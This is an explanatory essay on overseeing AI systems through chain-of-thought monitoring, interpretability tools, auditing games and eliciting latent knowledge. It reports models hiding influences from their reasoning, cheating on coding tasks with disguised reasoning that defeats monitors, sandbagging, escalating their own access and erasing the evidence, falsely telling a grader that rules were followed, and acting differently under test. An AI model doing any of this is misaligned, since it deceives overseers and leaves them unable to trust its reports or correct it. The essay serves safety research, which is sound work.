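Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 runs and ignores it in another 100. A monitor that flags 85 of the runs where the model used the hint, and wrongly flags 10 of the others, scores 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Duzan and Stickland put the overall results of Guan and colleagues at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which is good but far from perfect.

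A grid operator would need to know more than this score. A monitor that catches 75% of misbehaviour with no false alarms scores 0.75, and so does one that catches all misbehaviour but also flags a quarter of honest work. If the operator starts with a 1 in 10 suspicion that the AI is misbehaving, a clean report from the first monitor lowers it to about 1 in 37, while a clean report from the second lowers it to zero. For a decision of this size, the operator should prefer the second monitor despite its false alarms.

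In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI expects the advantage to grow as agents' actions become more complex.

Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. Both grounds for trusting written reasoning would lead us to expect this, because a model that writes more does more of its work in writing and has more chances to mention what it is doing.

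Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early stages and then stayed roughly level. The researchers caution that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

To study the effect of model size, they trained a series of models using a hundredfold range of computing power for pretraining, the initial training on text. A larger network computes more for each token, so it has more room to reason in its activations. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could reach similar capability to a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing to do so and was sometimes slightly less capable, a tradeoff the researchers call a *monitorability tax*. They trained each model only once,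 and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. Still, if a smaller model can do the job, letting it reason for longer is a practical option for the grid operator.

Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards also helped the monitor, with questions as blunt as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor gained more from the reasoning the model wrote while considering the question than from its answer. The private-space argument predicts this, because training shapes answers directly but mostly leaves the reasoning alone.

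The results were poor on one test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to say what pleases the user. A model can flatter someone without planning it, so it may have little to write down. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise its tests as tests. Most of the models in the study are now well over a year old.

### Can unfaithful reasoning still be informative?

Written reasoning is *faithful* to the degree that it states the factors that produced the answer. In a well-known test of this, reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. If a model picks the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it, the hint evidently changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. According to the summary in *Reasoning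 for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models often left them out of their reasoning.

Many researchers have taken results like this as a warning about chains of thought in general. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such reasoning makes models more accurate, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside them.

METR replied in 2025 that reasoning can be unfaithful and still contain what a monitor needs to know. Its researchers repeated Anthropic's experiment with several changes. They replaced the multiple-choice questions with free-response questions, so that models could not succeed by guessing. They also added more complicated clues, which the models struggled to use without writing out their reasoning, and counted only clues that the models used reliably. When the clues required written reasoning, the researchers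 found only three runs that looked unfaithful, and they suspected they might have mislabeled those.

They also built a detector that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the model used a clue, whether or not the model admits it. The detector was right on 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of the runs in which it hadn't. It still detected 99% of clue use when the clues were simple enough for the models to understand without writing anything.

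Reasoning can reveal something it doesn't mention. When a student copies the answer to a hard problem and then invents the working, the last line usually doesn't follow from the one before, so a teacher can conclude that the student copied even without a confession. However, METR's detector had an advantage that a grid inspector would lack, because its designers knew what sort of outside help to look for.

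Reasoning can also be faithful but useless to a monitor, as the grid AI's note to "stay in the fast range" was. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes the general point that readable and faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how far evidence about a model's internal workings can diverge from a monitor's performance, using three open-weight reasoning models. When the models reasoned about security flaws, probes and experimental changes to their activations suggested that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behavior. Yet even with the correct answer, a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result. When the models answered factual questions that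 came with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Monitorability matters more to the grid operator than faithfulness. The operator needs to reliably detect deceptive intent and unsanctioned subgoals, which doesn't require a true account of every step. Faithfulness still matters because an inspector who doesn't know what to look for depends on the AI to mention it.

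### Influences that models don't mention

Duzan and Stickland tested monitors on a harder problem than METR's clues. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, ratings, exam questions and coding tasks, and added a detail that should not have affected the result. For example, a choice between two flights came with a remark that people have criticised one airline's labour practices, a patient mentioned that Mercury was in retrograde, or an essay's author was the grader's boss. Each detail had an *explicit* version, in which the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so, and an *implicit* version, in which the user only mentioned it.

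When the models were told to conceal the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of the cases where their behaviour changed, because they tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. Without that instruction, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four types of task and 11 points lower in a third. On the everyday choices, the monitor caught only 16% of cases, even though the researchers had told it exactly which detail to look for. The g-mean² scores for implicit influence were 0.16 and 0.18 on two types of task, 0.49 on another and 0.81 on coding, where the monitor caught nearly everything.

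The researchers tried system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer, meant to keep models from being distracted by irrelevant details. With these prompts, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the details still influenced the models. The prompts seem to have led the models to give more respectable reasons for the same decisions.

The tasks differ in a way that may explain why this seems to conflict with METR's 99%. A hard mathematics problem has one answer, and if a model reaches it without the necessary working, the missing steps are noticeable. There are always good reasons to prefer one flight to another, so a model swayed by gossip can cite price and departure times, and its reasoning will look complete. Engineering decisions are often more like choosing a flight, because nearly any remote connection to a substation has some sensible justification.

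Duzan and Stickland also tested the necessity argument. They broke the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, which a model had to connect. In one example, an airline operates under licence from a company whose contractor uses another company, which had withheld overtime pay. Most models could not connect six links without writing out their reasoning, while Claude Sonnet and Opus could do so until the chain reached about fifteen links. When models had to reason in text to find the connection, detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

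So the need to write makes a large difference, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. One possible reason is that a model has to write to discover the fact, but the fact can then sway its decision without the model writing about it. The grid AI might likewise need to write pages to establish that a routine would preserve its access, and then adopt the routine for a reason it never states.

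These experiments mostly concern bias rather than deliberate plots. The explicit results suggest that models are bad at keeping a deliberate secret, but an unsanctioned subgoal doesn't have to start as a deliberate secret. If an AI has a slight, unstated preference for designs that keep it involved, the effect on eleven million lines of code could look much like the bias in these experiments.

### When the reasoning is the main clue

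Brodsky (2026) reported in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main sign that something has gone wrong. Shiromani and Richter measured this kind of failure using 1,095 cases where an AI agent had cheated on a coding task.

In about 77% of the cases, the agent's commands revealed the cheating. For example, an agent might have written the expected answer into the output file, which a monitor could catch without reading any reasoning. In the remaining 23%, the commands looked legitimate and only the reasoning revealed the intent. The researchers then had another AI rewrite the reasoning to read like honest engineering, leaving every command and result unchanged.

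The monitor's detection rate fell from 96% to 4% on cases that depended on the reasoning. It fell only from 98% to 73% across a random sample of all the cases, because most of the cheating was still visible in the commands. A developer who published only the overall figure would have made the monitor look much more robust than it was. Detection barely fell when the researchers paraphrased some of the reasoning without disguising its purpose, so the change of wording alone did not cause the drop.

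Stricter instructions to the monitor helped little, even when they warned it about this sort of disguise. The rewritten reasoning was accurate about what the agent did and false only about why, so the monitor found no contradiction when it compared the reasoning with the commands. Information from outside the transcript helped more. For the grid, that would mean independent tests of what the software does, so the operator would again have to judge the plan.

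Overall accuracy is the wrong figure for the grid operator in any case. Inspection is attractive because nobody can tell from eleven million lines of code whether the AI is cheating, so the whole decision resembles the 23%. If the operator initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that the AI is cheating, a clean report from this monitor on undisguised reasoning lowers that estimate to about 1 in 200. If the AI can disguise its reasoning as well as the rewriting did, a clean report leaves the estimate at about 1 in 10.

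Agents did not manage this by themselves. Shiromani and Richter asked three models to cheat on 27 tasks and describe their work innocently. After calibrating the monitor on each model's honest work, they caught all 127 cheats, though 13 only narrowly. When they added their own rewriting, they still caught 124. But in 111 of the 127 cases, the commands were suspicious enough to reveal the cheating, so only 16 cases resemble the operator's problem. All three cheats that the rewriting got past the monitor were among those 16. None of the agents had trained against the monitor or received feedback from it, so their failure to fool it is weaker evidence about an AI that has.

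## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

An AI can leave a motive out of its written reasoning, but if the motive changes what it does, something in its internal computation has to produce that change. The activations are therefore an obvious place to look when the written reasoning shows nothing suspicious. But they are hard to interpret because they are long lists of unlabelled numbers, one list for every token at every layer.

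Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has written about cognition-based oversight, starts from the pessimistic assumption that overseers cannot tell a good model from a bad one by how the models behave. Under that assumption, overseers can judge a model only by whether it performs the intended cognition.

### Same answers, different reasons

Marks makes the problem precise by reducing it to classifiers. Suppose the grid operator has two classifiers that sort substations into "working" and "faulty". One tracks the equipment, while the other tracks only the sensor readings. They agree on every substation until a sensor fails or somebody tampers with it. In symbols, C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in an ambiguous set, but the two differ on some inputs outside it. The operator has to work out which classifier will be right outside the set without any correctly labelled examples from there,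 but may examine how each one computes its answers.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a small case of this problem with a method they call SHIFT. Using Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right by using gender. Before they applied SHIFT, they tested the classifier on a balanced set, with men and women in both jobs. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. The researchers used the balanced set to evaluate their results, but SHIFT did not need it.

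SHIFT does need units that a person can read, and single numbers in an activation rarely have one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum of a few items from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, each *f* is the strength of that direction in this activation, and *c* is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *h* closely and penalises it for using many directions, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers call these directions *features*, and someone has to label each one, usually by looking at the passages where it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

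The SHIFT team estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers and kept the 67 with the largest effect. They read through these and found 55 that seemed to be about gender, including some that responded only to female pronouns. Setting the 55 to zero raised the accuracy on profession from 62% to 89%. Retraining the final step on the same lopsided biographies raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers had found and corrected the classifier's reliance on gender without any labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor.

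One reader objected that the SAE was trained on general web text, which mentions male nurses, so the labels may have depended on the kind of examples the method was not supposed to use. Marks replied that he expected the features to be about as easy to interpret if the SAE were trained only on the lopsided biographies. He granted that nobody could then rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought such a feature would be bizarre.

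The experiment was also easy for a more important reason, which is that anyone can see that pronouns are irrelevant to a person's job. Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely if one classifier uses a feature for "true" and the other uses one for "true according to smart humans", since a person reading the features could not tell which was which. He is more hopeful about the sensor case, where only the bad classifier has to represent sensors on every input. For the grid AI, this suggests that inspectors have a better chance of telling whether a choice depended on thinking about the reviewers than whether a figure for turbine response is the AI's honest best estimate.

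### One property at a time

Inspectors who already know what they are looking for can use a probe, which is much simpler than an SAE. They collect examples with and without the property, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Then they fit a list of weights *w* that gives high totals for examples with the property and low totals for the rest. For a text of *n* tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score of a basic linear probe is

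score = σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b)

Here w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, *b* shifts the result, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the shifted result to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For two tokens with activations (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), w·x is 2.5 and 0.5, which average 1.5. Adding *b* gives 0.5, so the score is about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags the text.

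Running a probe takes almost no extra computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses in the public versions of its Gemini models. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not deception by Gemini, but they show how the technique performs in real use. The best probes were about as accurate as having the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers got even better results by using the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model.

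They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging the scores across tokens makes this worse. If 20 tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. One of the team's remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, and it helped with long prompts. But none of their techniques did much to stop attackers who adapted their requests to get past the probe. An inspector looking for one bad routine among eleven million lines would face an extreme form of the length problem.

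Researchers can collect clear examples of requests for cyberattacks, but for deception they often have to rely on role-play. They have a model play an honest or a dishonest character, give it true or false statements to match the role, and train a probe on the difference in its internal activity. They have to hope that the same difference appears when a model deceives someone for reasons of its own.

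### Does the model use what a tool finds?

A model can represent something without acting on it. The grid AI may represent the reviewers' habits only because the project documents mention them. To find out whether a representation affects what a model does, researchers change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Switching off the gender features in SHIFT was one such test.

In *steering*, researchers add a direction to the activations instead. They record activations from prompts that differ in one respect, subtract one set from the other to get a vector *v*, and add it while the model works on something else:

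h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe steering Claude Opus 4.6 with a direction taken from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. Steering against this direction made the model voice less suspicion on three safety tests where it had shown suspicion, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

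Successful steering shows that a direction can influence a model's behaviour, but the direction's label may still be wrong. A vector called "honesty" might instead make the model more formal or more talkative.

### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features that researchers must label, and a probe detects only a property that researchers thought to look for. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English.

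In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a statement is true. At those placeholders, the researchers add the other model's recorded activations to the oracle's own. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after a passage.

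The oracles were then tested on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from a model with a secret. When asked directly for the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. With models that secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

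The wording of a question can also cause an oracle to answer wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about ten points. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems in the standard training data and in the word-guessing exercise. It suggests training on better conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once.

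A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't need a question or known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to a few hundred tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training makes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible on average, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor. The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

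FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two copies first practise on summaries of text, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4, and finish training at between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can get a high score on this measure without being true. The two copies could also have developed a private code that only looked like English, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that it relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

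A more immediate problem is that the descriptions often include invented details, such as names and phrases that don't occur in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes a claim that the model is planning to mislead a reviewer.

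Steering can partly check whether a description of a model's activations is accurate. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so the original description had probably captured a belief that influenced the choice.

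More training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All their measures improved early in training. Reconstruction kept improving, but some other measures later declined, including how often a description mentioned a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. They suggest that facts about the surrounding text may help reconstruct an activation more than the thoughts an auditor wants, and so displace those thoughts in the descriptions. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but doing this too strongly made them vague.

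Descriptions also seem poor at explaining why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked an AI to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including NLAs, did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how to use them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. In the grid example, an inspector might learn that the AI was thinking about reviewers when it chose a design, but not whether they were the reason for its choice.

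Describing activations in words also produces a lot of text. At ten tokens a line, the grid software is about 110 million tokens long. Describing one activation per token, at 300 tokens a description, would produce a text 300 times as long as the code. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by first averaging the activations over a stretch of text. This made it easier to catch a model inventing records over a whole passage, but harder to recover a secret word whose signal was strongest at a single point.

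### Hunting for planted secrets

Auditing games test these tools on models in which researchers have hidden something. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran one at AISI with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

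One of the underperformers, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model unless a password appeared in its input. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools used the usual four-space indentation. The three honest models were Baobab, which overused double negatives; Maple, which sometimes switched languages; and Yew, a small model made to look large by adding layers that did nothing. The red team was not allowed to train any model against white-box detectors.

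In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models. It classified one model out of five correctly. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two out of five correctly, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it no longer suspected Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew.

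The researchers assessed ten methods in all. They tried sandbagging probes, fuzzing and SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | What the investigators do | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompting | Try many instructions and look for jumps in score | Honest models often improved just as much |
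| User persona attacks | Have the model write the user's messages, in case it gives itself away | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Score activations for dishonesty | Pointed to Cedar, but also responded to double negatives |
| Sandbagging probes | Train a probe on deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Add noise to the activations and see whether scores rise | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
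| Sparse autoencoders | Look for suspicious features | Some promise, but perhaps not enough to win |
| Training on the same task | Train on one correct demonstration | Brought out the full ability of both underperformers, with some false alarms |
| Training on other tasks | Train on one test and measure another | Worked on Cedar but not on narrow underperformance |
| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to stop refusing requests | No effect |

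The deception probes gave clearly higher scores for Cedar than for any other model, across many tests. The blue team had this evidence in the first phase but set it aside, because it had already seen the probes respond to double negatives and couldn't be sure they had learned to recognise deception. If the grid operator's engineers got the same reading, they would have the same trouble deciding whether to believe it.

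In another game, auditors try to find the motive behind a model's behavior. For an audit in 2025, Marks and others trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Claude to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Auditors win if they discover that the model's odd habits all come from its knowledge of these biases.

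Earlier wins at this game depended on access to the data that had created the motive. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to AI auditors without that access. Auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and those with other tools won less than 3%. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea behind them. The choice of layer also mattered, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell in advance which layer to read. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through didn't.

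The widest comparison is less favourable to white-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. When a helper AI generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, the success rate rose to 58%. No white-box tool did as well as the best text-based one, and steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

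White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. The tools didn't help with models that had learned from demonstrations or had received the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to make use of good evidence, because it didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't form the right hypothesis from what it saw.

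### What developers find in their own models

Anthropic now uses white-box tools in the audits it publishes with each new model, in documents called system cards. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLA descriptions referred to the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and to parts of the exploit as deliberately innocent-looking. In another case, the same model was told not to use a type of shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

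Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. This evidence helps distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake, which written reasoning alone may not do.

The most common finding is that models recognise tests without mentioning it. Researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the description of the model's internal activity at any of those tokens referred to a test. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 16% of responses were test-aware, although the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The method can also miss awareness that the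 model states openly. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning, because the 50 tokens often came from other parts of a long response.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the accompanying audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appeared to affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, where cheema (2026) complains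 that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much worse the model might act when it believes a situation is real.

### Too few known deceptions

To measure how often a detector misses deception, researchers need cases they already know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such cases and faces several obstacles to collecting them.

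One obstacle to testing detectors that read a model's activations is that a transcript may not show what the model believed or intended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the moment it wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that it had worked out 491 beforehand and noticed the conflict as it wrote, without having planned to deceive anyone. Someone labelling this transcript for a test set could reasonably disagree. If they used the activations to choose the label, they could not use the case to test such a detector.

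People have also recognised few serious natural cases. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, so the monitoring provided no natural examples of either for testing a detector.

Researchers therefore create the deception themselves, by asking a model to play a liar or training it to hide something, and it is hard to say how well the results apply to deception that arises in ordinary training. The artificial cases may be easier to detect, because narrow training can leave traces in the activations that a motive acquired in ordinary training would not. They may also be harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that their underperforming models may have had no clear concept of what they were doing, whereas a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch.

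Having few known deceptions to test on adds to the uncertainty. If a detector catches all five known deceptions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the detector would have to catch about 300 known deceptions without a miss, and these would have to resemble the one the operator is worried about.

Researchers can partly get around this problem when measuring test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, but they could change how likely it was to believe so. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more natural, and steered the model towards or away from suspicion. Their measurements generally moved in the expected direction each time. This is good evidence that the method tracks something real, but it does not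 show that a reading of 20% means the model believes there is a 20% chance it is in a test. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds for deception detectors and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own. Researchers can make a test more realistic by rewriting the prompt, but they have no similar way to give a model a motive for deceiving people without planting that motive themselves.

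## Can an AI be made to report what it knows about its own plan?

Probes and the other tools for reading activations are used to look for signs that an AI is scheming. A more ambitious goal is to extract what the AI knows about the effects of its plan. The grid operator could then ask whether the AI will still be able to control the substations after the handover, and get the answer the AI relies on in its own planning, without anyone having to read the code.

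Making an AI truthfully report what it knows about its plan would catch more than deceit. Suppose the AI foresaw that its price changes would bankrupt small suppliers and didn't think it mattered. An inspector looking for bad intentions would find none, but a truthful answer to "Who will lose money?" would reveal the problem. This method would still miss honest mistakes, because an AI can't report what it doesn't know.

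### Paying an AI to explain itself

Paul Christiano called an early version of this the *informed oversight* problem. An overseer trains an AI by scoring its actions, but the AI knows things about those actions that the overseer doesn't. In one example, the AI is supposed to produce original art. It knows whether it copied a picture, but an overseer who has never seen the original may give the copy full marks. This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent than the AI.

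One remedy is to let the overseer see the AI's thought processes as well as its actions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Informed oversight* points out that the overseer then has to understand something about how the AI's mind is organised, and that a solution that assumed less would be better.

Christiano also raised the possibility of having the AI explain each action, and rewarding it with a score for the action plus a score for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out a flaw in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, where he notes that a good explanation can lower the overseer's opinion of the action. Suppose a copied picture earns 8 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 3 if not, and a full explanation earns 2. The AI then gets 3 + 2 = 5 points for admitting the copying and 8 for keeping quiet.

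### The diamond in the vault

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. It describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so the owner builds an AI to run it. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a network that receives the footage so far from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would like best.

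Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the owner judges them by the footage. But the footage would look just as good if the AI had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The owner can add more cameras, but a capable enough AI may find a plan that fools the owner anyway.

The predictor must have worked out what will happen to the camera, or it couldn't have predicted the picture so accurately. This knowledge is *latent*, meaning the predictor uses it internally but doesn't output it. ARC proposes training an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain questions about the physical world. They count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong and the AI knows better.

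The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also be honest about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

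| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

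The translator and the simulator give different answers only in the last row, which people can't label correctly. They agree on every case in the training data, so they have the same training error, like the two substation classifiers that differ only when a sensor fails. Adding harder cases can make things worse, because if people label one wrongly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the translator.

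Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that answers every question with whatever the questioner is most likely to believe, so it says yes when asked if it is now completely honest.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

ARC studies this problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a plausible situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. One such situation defeats the proposal. ARC sets this standard because it fears that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

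In the simplest version of the game, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault.

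The builder might start with better data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others would be fooled, so a reporter that copies the observer would give a wrong answer and be penalized. The breaker replies that training could produce a reporter that simulates a more careful human, who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

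Alternatively, the builder can *penalise complexity*, by training the reporter to minimise

training error + λ × complexity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two reporters have the same error, so the simpler one wins. That ought to be the translator, since it needs only a dictionary between the two nets, while the simulator needs a full model of how people reason. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning doesn't. If the simulator has a complexity of 50 and the translator 10, training favours the translator. With a much larger predictor the translator's complexity might reach 200, and training would favour the simulator.

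Penalising computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The breaker replies that the training questions may be too easy for simulating a human to take much computing time, while even looking things up could take a lot in a predictor with ten trillion variables. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of training questions might still make this idea work.

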